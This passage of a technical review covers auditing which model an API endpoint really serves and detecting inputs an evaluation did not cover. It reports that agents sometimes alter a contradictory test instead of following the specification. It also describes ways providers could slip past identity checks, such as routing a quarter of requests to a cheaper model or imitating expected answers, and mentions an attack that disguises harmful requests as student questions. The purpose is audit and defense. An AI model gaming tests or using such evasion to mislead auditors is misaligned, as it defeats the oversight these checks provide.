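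Their own method, LIDAR, identifies the model from the way it works. The evaluator gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in an ordinary version and a changed one:

| Task | What changes in the second version | What LIDAR records |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The instructions now require a test run | Whether and how the agent checks its last edit |
| Run the tests, then fix a bug | The first test run fails with a temporary error | Whether the agent retries at once or looks for the cause |
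| Rewrite a function to a specification | One supplied test contradicts the specification | Whether the agent follows the specification or alters the test |

Agents can produce the same correct code in recognisably different ways. In one run of the first task, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked up related code and ran the tests.

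LIDAR converts the six runs into 272 numbers, 144 of which describe behaviour in a particular version of a task, such as whether the agent tested its code before or after the final edit. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations across the six runs. For each known model, Wang and colleagues collected 15 sets of six runs in each harness. LIDAR attributes a new set to the model whose earlier sets are most similar, after allowing for how much each number normally varies and which numbers vary together.

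LIDAR identified the correct model 91% of the time in the OpenCode harness, 96% in mini-swe-agent and 99% in OpenHands. The best of three existing methods, an adaptation of the maximum mean discrepancy test, scored between 67% and 81%. The mini-swe-agent result is the most convincing because the researchers had chosen the method's design using the other two harnesses.

Leaving out the task with the contradictory test lowered accuracy the most, by 7 points, compared with about 3 points for either of the others. LIDAR also remained accurate on six models when a system prompt hid or changed the model's name, losing at most about 6 points. Nobody has yet tested it against a provider that trains a cheap model to imitate how an expensive one carries out tasks.

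LIDAR needs a separate set of runs for each harness, so it cannot yet identify the model in a product whose harness is unknown. It also assumes that one model handles every step, but some agents send different steps to different models.

### Models missing from the comparison

All the accuracy figures so far for naming an exact model or instance come from closed-set tests, in which the right answer is always among the known candidates. A closed-set method cannot return "none of these", so it assigns an unknown model to the closest match among those candidates. Bruckner's family test suggests that this match often belongs to a different family from the unknown model.

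Parikh's score shows how this happens, because it ranks the candidates without measuring whether any of them fits well. If an endpoint gave only answers that no known model had given, and all the profiles were the same size, all 94 models would tie and the method would name the first in alphabetical order. New models appear every few weeks, so a list of candidates soon becomes incomplete.

Open-set identification allows the answer "unknown". Verification can reject an unfamiliar model because it applies a threshold to the distance. Open-set identification needs a similar threshold on how well the best candidate fits. This threshold is difficult to set because the evaluator has no samples from the models it should reject.

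Richardeau and colleagues work around this problem by hiding some of the known instances from the classifier and treating them as unknown when setting the threshold. They then tested FLIPS with about 10% of the instances missing from its records. It flagged 41% of the unseen samples, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 checks, it would catch about 40 of 96 unseen samples and wrongly flag about 130 known ones. The original abstract reported 90% accuracy in the open-set test, but the corrected figure is 66%.

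The task is hard because the unseen instances are similar to known ones. For 91% of the unseen samples, the instance that FLIPS chose differed from the true one in only one respect, such as the system prompt. Detection was much better when every unseen instance differed from all the known ones in at least two respects.

LIDAR did better, though on an easier problem, since it had to recognise new models and not new settings of a known one. Wang and colleagues gave it 16 known models, used four others to develop the detector and tested it on a final four that it had never met:

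| Harness | Known models accepted and correctly named | Unknown models wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 73.0% | 12.3% |

Now that LIDAR can reject unknown models, it fails to name over a quarter of the runs by known models in two of the harnesses and nearly a quarter in the third. Using fewer samples to set the threshold reduced wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but LIDAR then correctly named only 59% of samples from known models. The figures for unknown models are less certain than their decimal places suggest, because they come from four clusters of repeated runs, one per model. A fifth model could be much easier or harder to reject.

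A threshold that works perfectly on familiar examples can fail on new ones. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognise model families from the number of input tokens that an endpoint reports for a set of prompts. The method made no mistakes during development, but it could be applied to only half of the held-out pairs of endpoints, and among those it recognised only half of the true matches. The paper recommends fixing the threshold before looking at the held-out data and reporting "could not measure" separately from "does not match".

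## What a failed identity check shows

When an endpoint's answers differ from a reference, it is tempting to conclude that the provider swapped the model. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The difference is real and not an accident of sampling.
2. The reference answers came from the model that the endpoint is supposed to serve.
3. A different model caused the difference, and not a setting or some added text.
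4. The provider made the change, and did so on purpose.

A statistical test can only rule out chance variation in sampling. The other premises need separate evidence, and audits from 2026 include cases where each of them is false or doubtful.

### An audit of 96 endpoints

In October 2026, Parikh used the one-word questions and the likelihood score to audit open models on OpenRouter, where several providers usually host the same model. Parikh sent requests to one provider at a time and asked each endpoint all 96 questions four times. The audit cost $7.20 and produced usable results for 96 endpoints of 13 models.

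Parikh checked each endpoint in two ways. The first, identification, ranked 94 known models by how well each explained the endpoint's answers, and the endpoint passed if the claimed model came first. The second, a peer test, compared the endpoint's answers with those from other providers of the same model on the same day. Parikh corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to at most about 5% of the flagged endpoints.

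Identification matched 92 of the 96 endpoints to their claimed models. The peer test flagged 22 endpoints, including all four that failed identification. The other 18 differed from their peers but still resembled the claimed model more than any other. Chance should account for only about one of the 22, so most of these differences are real. But the audit confirmed a swapped model at one endpoint and found it possible at three more, so a failed peer test usually did not mean that the model had been swapped.

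| Claimed model | Best match | Rank of claimed model | Margin per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | −7.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | −2.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | −0.25 |

The margin is the claimed model's log score minus the highest log score among the other models, averaged over the questions. Among the 92 endpoints that passed, the median margin was +1.6 and the lowest was +0.12, so the DeepSeek endpoint only narrowly failed. But none of the four endpoints matched its claimed model when Parikh repeated the questions four days later, with or without a system prompt.

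#### Llama 4 Maverick

The Maverick endpoint was almost certainly serving Google's Gemma 4. Parikh asked it for the date, any instructions it had received, and its name and maker, three times each. Two of the three answers about its name gave Gemma 4, while answers from two other Maverick hosts always named Llama and Meta.

A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but the bill pointed the same way. Providers charge by the token, and each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The endpoint's input counts were exactly those of Gemma 4:

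| Message | This endpoint | Gemma 4 at its own hosts | Maverick at other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

A fixed block of added text would have raised all three of Maverick's token counts by the same amount, but the excesses were 5, 3 and 3.

Parikh informed the provider and OpenRouter on 14 October. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter, and Parikh does not say why. On the day of the audit, Parikh also made ten calls to Maverick that let OpenRouter choose the provider. Four of them returned this endpoint's token counts, so an evaluator who requested Maverick by name could have measured Gemma much of the time.

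#### Kimi K2.5

The Kimi K2.5 endpoint matched its predecessor, Kimi K2, most likely because its host had switched reasoning off. The endpoint answered without reasoning, while its peers reasoned on every call. When Parikh switched reasoning off at the peers, all three that returned usable answers also matched Kimi K2. The fingerprint cannot rule out that the host was serving Kimi K2, because the two models give the same answers with reasoning off.

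#### DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2

The evidence about the DeepSeek endpoint is contradictory. Its best match changed from Qwen 3.8 27B to Grok 4.5 in later runs. It used 2,100 to 3,800 reasoning tokens on simple questions, while another host of the same model used at most 485. Its reasoning included the line "You are a large language model, trained by Google". But its replies named DeepSeek, and its token counts matched those from DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a fixed 79 tokens. Parikh thinks the evidence points away from the claimed weights but leaves the case unresolved.

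The Mistral endpoint belongs to Mistral itself, which may have been serving a newer release under the older name, or the right weights with 12 tokens of added text. The two releases share a tokenizer, so the bill could not distinguish them, and this case also remains unresolved.

### Differences that disappear on a retest

Some failures are temporary. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays, services that resell access to other companies' models. For each model, the researchers asked every relay 25 questions five times and compared its accuracy with that of the official API for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the official model answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong.

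Wu and colleagues repeated the test on 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days. Five of the 14 that failed the first round passed the second, and two that had passed the first round failed. Three of the five had trailed the official model by less than 9 percentage points, so a small change may have been enough to move them across the threshold. The test also treated repeated answers to one question as independent, which makes small gaps look more certain than they are. The other two gaps fell from 18 and 24 points to 1 and 3, which more likely reflects a real change at the relay. The researchers did not retest the official APIs against themselves, so they don't know how often the verdict changes by chance.

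### When the reference is at fault

The peer test in Parikh's audit also flagged the two Maverick endpoints that matched Maverick. There were only three Maverick endpoints and one was serving Gemma, so half of the answers that each matching endpoint was compared with came from Gemma. An auditor who relied on the peer test alone would have suspected all three.

Using the developer's own service as the reference does not always solve this problem. An auditor who trusted Mistral's API would probably have concluded that the other three hosts of Mistral Small 3.2 were wrong, although all three matched the claimed model. *API-TAIL* describes a Qwen model whose developer applied a penalty that discourages repetition. The researchers' test flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits when the settings they treated as honest excluded such penalties, and in 3.5% when they included them.

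Comparing two hosts also does not show which one has departed from the original. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that were supposed to serve the same model, and ten of them were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, not far below the median of 0.463 for different models. Bruckner notes that updated weights, lower precision or caching could explain such gaps without any fraud.

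### Added text and billed tokens

Providers often charge for text they add before the user's message, because it costs money to process. Hosts of the same model should use the same tokenizer, so an auditor can send them all the same message and compare how many input tokens they bill. If one host bills for more, the auditor can send a longer message to help find out why. The excess stays the same if the host adds a fixed block of text, but it usually changes if the host uses a different tokenizer.

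Parikh found that 19 of 95 endpoints charged for more input tokens than their peers did, so added text or a different conversation format is common. These changes usually leave the model recognisable, since 15 of the 19 endpoints still matched the claimed model. The Kimi K2.5 endpoint charged for 19 extra tokens, but for only one when Parikh supplied a system prompt, probably because the host was adding a default prompt that the user's own prompt replaced.

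Billed tokens give only a lower bound on added text, because a provider may not charge for all of it. Parikh asked models for the date without telling them what it was. GPT-5.5 and three earlier OpenAI models answered correctly, but GPT-5.6 did not. The question was billed as 11 input tokens on all five models, so the four that answered correctly must have received the date in text that was not billed.

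Even the lower bound depends on relays reporting their token usage honestly. For one request that the official API counted as 36 input tokens, two of Wu and colleagues' relays reported 4,416. They listed 4,224 of these as read from a cache of previously processed text, as would happen if the relays had added a long system prompt. But relays write their own usage reports, so an inflated count would look the same. Wu and colleagues could check only one of the relays with such large excesses against its account balance, and that relay was charging customers for the extra tokens.

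### How often honest endpoints fail

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often added text leads to a false accusation that a model has been swapped. They took five small open models, left the weights unchanged and added one of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant." or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. They then compared each model's behaviour with and without each prompt, which gave 15 comparisons in which the model had not been swapped.

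The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test reported a difference in 10 of the 15 comparisons (67%), and the rank-based test in 8 (53%). Adding a single space made the MMD test reject three of the five models. These rates are rough because there were only five models, but *API-TAIL* had a similar result with an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, flagging it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

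The rejections were correct, because a system prompt changes the distribution of answers. The mistake is to treat a rejection as evidence of a different model.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, and another 200 serve the right model with an added system prompt. Suppose also that a test flags all 50 wrong models, 67% of the endpoints with added prompts and 5% of the remaining 750. It would flag about 222 endpoints, of which only 23% would be serving the wrong model.

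It is unclear how many providers add hidden prompts. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported token counts that did not fit the model's official chat template, the standard wrapper around each message. Some of these endpoints reported too few tokens or a count that varied, so the 44% is not the share with hidden prompts. Only nine consistently reported the same number of extra tokens, and for five of those the excess was a single token.

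Their own method, AgentProv, is less sensitive to added text because it doesn't use the text the model writes. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as four differently named functions for adding a calendar event, and records which one the model picks. It compares how often each tool is picked with the frequencies for a reference, over 20 tasks with 50 samples each. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and wrongly rejected only 1 of the 15 unchanged models. At that rate, about half of the flagged endpoints in the example above would be serving the wrong model. But in a further trial, AgentProv wrongly rejected 2 of 6 unchanged models when the added prompt called for one well-formed call from a fixed list of tools.

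An identity check that is unaffected by the system prompt suits an auditor who wants to know which weights an endpoint serves, but it could miss a new system prompt that changes the refusal rate.

### Who made the change, and why

A request may pass through several companies, and the user sees only the final answer. All of Parikh's calls went through OpenRouter, so even the text added to first-party models could have come from either OpenRouter or the developer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible reasons for replacing a model, and even the strong evidence against the Maverick endpoint does not show which of these applies.

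Audits of resellers have found much larger differences than Parikh did, but they do not establish the causes either. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the official versions of 24 models and applied them to ten gateways, which offer many companies' models through one interface. The classifier recognised 97% of GPT-5 answers from the official API, and between 13% and 97% of those from each of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5. Each figure is based on 275 answers, so sampling noise cannot explain a drop to 13%, but added instructions might explain part of it. Two gateways also charged 7.6% and 62.8% more for GPT-4o than their own published prices and token counts implied, for unknown reasons.

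*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that resell restricted models without saying where they get them. The researchers identified 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check. The researchers call a claim deceptive only when the fingerprint matches a particular other model, and they add that even a match does not establish the operator's intent.

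An evaluator often doesn't need to know who is to blame for a failed check. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow services. Whatever the cause, the official score doesn't reflect the performance that users of those services get. Accusing the provider requires more evidence, such as the matching token counts in the Maverick case.

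### What a passed check leaves open

The reverse inference, that an endpoint which passes must be serving the claimed model, is also weak. Wu and colleagues mixed answers from the official GPT-6 Astra with answers from its cheaper relative GPT-6 Luna and ran their accuracy test on the mixtures:

| Share of answers from GPT-6 Luna | Mixtures flagged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 77.7% |
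| 100% | 100% |

A relay could therefore send a quarter of its requests to the cheaper model and almost always pass. The real detection rates are probably even lower, because the researchers chose the questions using the same Luna answers.

A test designed for partial substitution can have the same problem when the models are closely related. *API-TAIL* usually detected a substitute that supplied a quarter of the answers. But when the substitute was the previous Qwen release on its developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even with 400 requests.

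Passing an identification test does not guarantee the same behaviour either. Parikh's audit included 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 14 of them matched the claimed model. Yet eleven of the 15 reasoned on nearly every call, three never did and one did so on 38% of calls. A refusal rate measured at a host that uses reasoning might not apply at one that doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a pass also covers only the period of the test, because a provider can change the model afterwards. And a provider who knows the questions could imitate the expected answers.

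### What hardware attestation would add

Behavioural checks infer the model from its answers. Hardware attestation instead gives the user signed evidence of which weights the server loaded. According to Parikh, Cai and colleagues consider checks based on software alone unreliable and propose this approach. It works roughly as follows:

1. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a region of the hardware that even the server's operating system cannot read or alter.
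2. The hardware records a digest of the server software, a short string that changes if any part of the software changes. The software computes a similar digest of the model's weights.
3. The processor signs the digests with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the digests with the expected ones.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes keeping the weights secret but making the server software open source, so users can confirm that it reports the digest of the weights correctly. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further and ties the weights, the input and the system prompt to each output. Such a record could have resolved the Mistral case by showing whether the company was serving a newer release or adding text to the old one.

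Attestation requires the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware and a published copy of the expected digest. For a closed model, only the developer can publish that digest. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as strong as the hardware's isolation and the user's trust in its manufacturer. A relay could also alter an answer undetected after it leaves the protected server, unless the user can check a signature on the answer itself.

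A digest is also stricter than most evaluators need. An 8-bit copy of a model has a different digest from the 16-bit original, even if users would never be able to tell the two models apart. The mismatch proves that the weights changed, but the evaluator still has to measure whether the model behaves differently.

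## Detecting inputs unlike those in the evaluation

An endpoint may serve the same model that an evaluator tested and still receive requests that the test did not cover. An out-of-distribution detector looks for such requests by scoring how much each input differs from a reference set and flagging inputs that score above a threshold. A flagged input differs from the reference set, but the model may still handle it well.

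*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, under which an input x is out of distribution when p(x) < ε. Here p(x) is the probability of x under the distribution that the reference set represents, and ε is a small number that the evaluator chooses. The definition cannot be applied until the evaluator decides which distribution p stands for.

### Out of which distribution?

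In most research on these detectors, the reference set is the model's training data. This works well for a small model with one task. If a model has learned only to summarise news articles, a cooking recipe is clearly unfamiliar. A current language model, however, is pretrained on web pages and books and then fine-tuned on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, and the evaluator's prompts differ from both.

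Suppose a bank fine-tunes a general model on its customers' questions about accounts and cards. An evaluator then gives the model 500 requests for help committing fraud and counts how often it refuses. A customer asks, "My mother died last week. How do I close her account?"

| Reference set | Does it contain similar text? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Yes, on many advice pages and forums |
| Fine-tuning data: the bank's customer questions | Yes, probably a few examples |
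| Evaluation prompts: requests for help with fraud | No |

A request to forge a bank statement would resemble inputs in the evaluation but not those in the fine-tuning data. Knowing that an input resembles one set therefore gives the evaluator little evidence about whether it resembles another.

The usual definition of an out-of-distribution input is hard to apply to models pretrained on web-scale data, because almost any ordinary request resembles something in that data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs as blurry for this reason. Hofmann and colleagues add that developers often keep the training data secret, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which data should count.

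An evaluator avoids these problems by using the evaluation prompts as the reference set. The evaluator has all of them, and the measured behaviour rate is an average over them. The customer's question about closing an account is unfamiliar for this purpose because the refusal rate on fraud requests is no evidence of how the model will answer it. Most published experiments use other reference sets, but the methods need only a collection of texts, so an evaluator can use evaluation prompts. The main practical difference is that an evaluation may have only a few hundred prompts.

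### Thresholds and error rates

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores give 50%. A figure well below 50% means the detector tends to give familiar inputs the higher scores.

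The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. The evaluator rarely has good examples of the unfamiliar inputs to come, so the threshold has to come from familiar ones:

1. Set aside some of the evaluation prompts.
2. Build the detector from the rest.
3. Score the prompts that were set aside.
4. Choose the threshold that only 5% of them exceed.

The detector should then flag about 5% of new inputs that come from the same distribution as the evaluation. With 100 held-out prompts, the true false positive rate could easily be from 1.6% to 9.9%. With 1,000, the range narrows to between 3.7% and 6.4%. If the evaluation consists of templates with many variants each, the evaluator should hold out whole templates. Otherwise every held-out prompt will have a near-copy in the reference set, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will flag too many familiar inputs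 when it is used.

A second common measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. This rate can be high even when the AUROC looks good. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2 respectively, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 92%, but catching 95% of the unfamiliar inputs means flagging 36% of the familiar ones.

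Papers define this measure in two opposite ways. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition above. Hofmann and colleagues instead set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. The tables below label their figure as what it is, a rate of missed detections.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. The same problem affects identity checks when few endpoints serve the wrong model. False alarms matter less if a person reads the flagged requests to decide what to add to the evaluation than if the system refuses to answer them.

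### Likelihood and the likelihood ratio

The most direct way to score an input is to fine-tune a language model on the reference set and compute the probability, or likelihood, it gives to the input. A low likelihood should mean that the input is unfamiliar. In practice this fails badly, partly because the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, so short texts look familiar whatever they are about. If each token has a probability of 0.1, a text of 20 tokens has a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰ and one of 400 tokens 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

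In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, as the familiar texts. With likelihoods from Llama 2 7B, the AUROC for detecting single sentences from film reviews was 0.8%, meaning the score ranked nearly every sentence as more familiar than nearly every post. For full-length film reviews, the AUROC was 75.5%. Both sets of texts are about films, so their difference in length probably explains the gap.

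Length cannot explain every failure of this kind. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Nalisnick and others found in 2018 that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data, even though all the images were the same size. A model can assign a high probability to a simple input even when its training data contained nothing similar.

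Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the T tokens of the text:

$$\mathrm{perplexity}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

It still can't distinguish a text that resembles the reference set from one that is merely easy to predict.

The likelihood ratio deals with both problems by comparing two models. If p_base is the model before fine-tuning and p_ft is the same model after fine-tuning on the reference set, the score is

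$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{ft}}(x)}$$

Suppose two texts have these likelihoods:

| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.00001 |
| B | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³³ | 1,000 |

Fine-tuning made text A 100,000 times more likely and text B 1,000 times less likely, so A is the one that resembles the reference set. Using only the likelihood under the fine-tuned model would wrongly pick B, because B is still the more likely text under that model.

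The theoretical argument for the ratio is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the evaluator knew the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, no other score could catch more unfamiliar inputs at the same false positive rate. Nobody knows the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so Zhang and colleagues use the base model as a stand-in, reasoning that it has learned human language in general. In their experiment with 20 Newsgroups, the ratio raised the AUROC to 100.0% for the sentences and the full reviews.

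The ratio works less well on short questions, which contain too little text to compare. For these, Zhang and colleagues have the fine-tuned model write an answer and then score the question and answer together. In their example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems was asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States. It calculated what percentage of the states had one and ended with "The answer is: 30". Including such an odd answer in the score makes the question easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

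An evaluator could fine-tune an open model on the evaluation prompts and use the same ratio. A few hundred prompts may not be enough, because the model could memorise their exact wording, and even a simple rephrasing would then look new.

### Distances between embeddings

Many detectors avoid likelihoods and work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Let z be the embedding of the input and μ the average embedding of the reference set. The ordinary distance between z and μ treats every direction alike, but prompts in the reference set may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

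$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

Take embeddings of only two numbers, centred on (0, 0), with variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both at an ordinary distance of 4 from the centre. Their Mahalanobis distances differ:

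$$d(4,0) = \sqrt{\frac{4^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{1}} = 2, \qquad d(0,4) = \sqrt{\frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{4^2}{1}} = 4$$

The point (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the centre, which is not very unusual, but (0, 4) is four standard deviations away because the reference prompts vary less in that direction. Ganguly and colleagues compared the two distances on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. The ordinary distance had an AUROC of 73.3%, and the Mahalanobis distance had one of 94.4%.

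The covariance matrix is hard to estimate from a small evaluation. For embeddings of 1,024 numbers, it has 524,800 distinct entries. With only 500 prompts, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula can't be used. The evaluator would first have to compress the embeddings or simplify the matrix.

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the reference set has one centre. Suppose half the prompts in an evaluation are about mathematics, with embeddings near −5 on some scale, and half are about medicine, with embeddings near 5. The average is 0, so an input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and is classed as familiar, although no prompt in the evaluation is near it.

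A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this mistake because it scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest reference prompt. In the example, the input at 0 is about 5 away from its nearest neighbour, while an input about mathematics is close to many prompts. With k = 1, a single unusual prompt in the evaluation makes every input near it look covered. With a large k, the detector may flag inputs on a subject that the evaluation covers with only a few prompts.

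### Learning which tokens matter

Both distances require a single embedding for the whole input, but a language model produces one for every token. The usual solution is to average them, which can discard the information that would reveal an unfamiliar input. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with inputs of two tokens. In familiar inputs, the token embeddings lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and in unfamiliar ones, near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The average is near (0, 0) in both cases, so a detector that uses only the average cannot distinguish them.

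Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights. For token embeddings z₁ to z_S and a learned direction w, the pooled embedding is

$$\bar z = \sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot z_s)}{\sum_{t}\exp(\beta\, w\cdot z_t)}$$

where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along w. In the two-token example, let w = (1, 1) and β = 1. For a familiar input, w·z is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the weights are 0.982 and 0.018 and the pooled embedding is (0.96, 0.96). For an unfamiliar input, w·z is zero for both tokens, the weights are equal and the pooled embedding is (0, 0). The two kinds of input are now easy to separate.

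AP-OOD pools all the tokens of the reference set in the same way to get a typical value μ, and adds up the squared differences over M learned directions:

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_j\cdot \bar z_j - w_j\cdot\mu_j\right)^2$$

Training chooses directions along which familiar inputs stay close to the typical value, and a penalty stops the directions from shrinking to zero. Training needs no unfamiliar examples but can use them if they are available. The formula reduces to the squared Mahalanobis distance when β = 0 and there are as many directions as the embedding has dimensions.

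Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that had learned to summarise BBC news articles. The unfamiliar inputs came from four other collections: CNN and Daily Mail articles, stories from many other news publications, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. The missed share is the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that pass when 95% of familiar ones do:

| Method | AUROC, CNN and Daily Mail | Missed, CNN and Daily Mail | AUROC, average of four | Missed, average of four |
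|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54% | 99% | 80% | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69% | 92% | 88% | 40% |
| Deep SVDD | 76% | 74% | 92% | 28% |
| AP-OOD | 97% | 13% | 99% | 5% |

Deep SVDD is an older method that trains a small network to map familiar inputs close to a single point. Every method except nearest neighbours detected nearly all the Reddit posts, and all four detected nearly all the dialogues. Only AP-OOD reliably distinguished one publisher's news from another's.

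AP-OOD's advantage was much smaller on a translation model. Using the embeddings of the model's outputs, it had an average AUROC of 77% over eight unfamiliar collections and missed 70% of the inputs. Perplexity, which had done poorly on summaries, had an AUROC of 72% and missed fewer inputs than the embedding methods other than AP-OOD. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that a sentence has few good translations but an article has many good summaries, so an improbable summary is weaker evidence that something is wrong. The best detector therefore depends on the task. Hofmann and colleagues also concede that a detector's success on some collections may not show how well it will do on others, since nobody can test more than a small part of what users might send.

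### Trust The Typical

Trust The Typical (T3), a safety filter by Ganguly and colleagues, learns what safe prompts look like and flags anything that departs from them. Most filters instead learn to recognise known kinds of harmful request, so an attacker can get around them with a new kind.

Its reference set contains about 40,000 safe prompts in equal parts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions for language models. Three embedding models represent each prompt. For each embedding, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It draws a ball around every new prompt in the same way, using the other new prompts. It then computes four numbers:

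- **Precision** is 1 if the new prompt lies inside the ball of at least one reference prompt, and 0 if not.
- **Density** measures how many reference balls contain the new prompt.
- **Recall** is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 if not.

Three embeddings give twelve numbers for each prompt. A simple statistical model, fitted only to safe prompts, scores how unusual the combination is. The results below are for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the familiar values. They compare its false positive rate at 95% detection with the lowest rate among the other methods in the same experiment:

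| Harmful texts from | T3's AUROC | T3's false positives | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 99.1% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 95.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0% | 58.5% | 36.0% |

The main claim for T3 on OffensEval is a 37-fold reduction in false positives over the best alternative. That figure compares T3 with DuoGuard, a specialised safety model with a false positive rate of 75.2%. Perspective API, the toxicity classifier in Richter and colleagues' experiments, did better than DuoGuard, and T3's reduction relative to it is about 26-fold. T3 was very good on offensive posts but unusable on HarmBench, where it would have to flag more than half of all safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

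The safe test prompts came from the same three collections as the reference set, while the harmful texts came from elsewhere. Part of T3's success may therefore come from detecting the difference between social media posts and instructions, and it might flag a friendly post too. Recall and coverage also depend on the other new prompts in the batch. Harmful posts from one collection resemble each other, which shrinks the balls around them and makes them look more isolated. They could be harder to detect when mixed into ordinary traffic.

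Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 and other methods on pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which people had preferred one response to the other. With the preferred responses as the reference set, no method did much better than chance at flagging the rejected ones. The preferred responses included profanity, and the two in a pair often differed by only a few words. But T3 had an AUROC of 98% against an attack that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions.

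For an evaluator, the familiar and unfamiliar inputs may be reversed. T3 treats AdvBench prompts as unfamiliar, but for someone who has measured refusals on AdvBench, they are the reference set, and an ordinary request for a recipe is an input the test did not cover. T3 should be practical with such a reference set, since its AUROC reached about 90% with only 1,000 reference prompts.

### Following features through the layers

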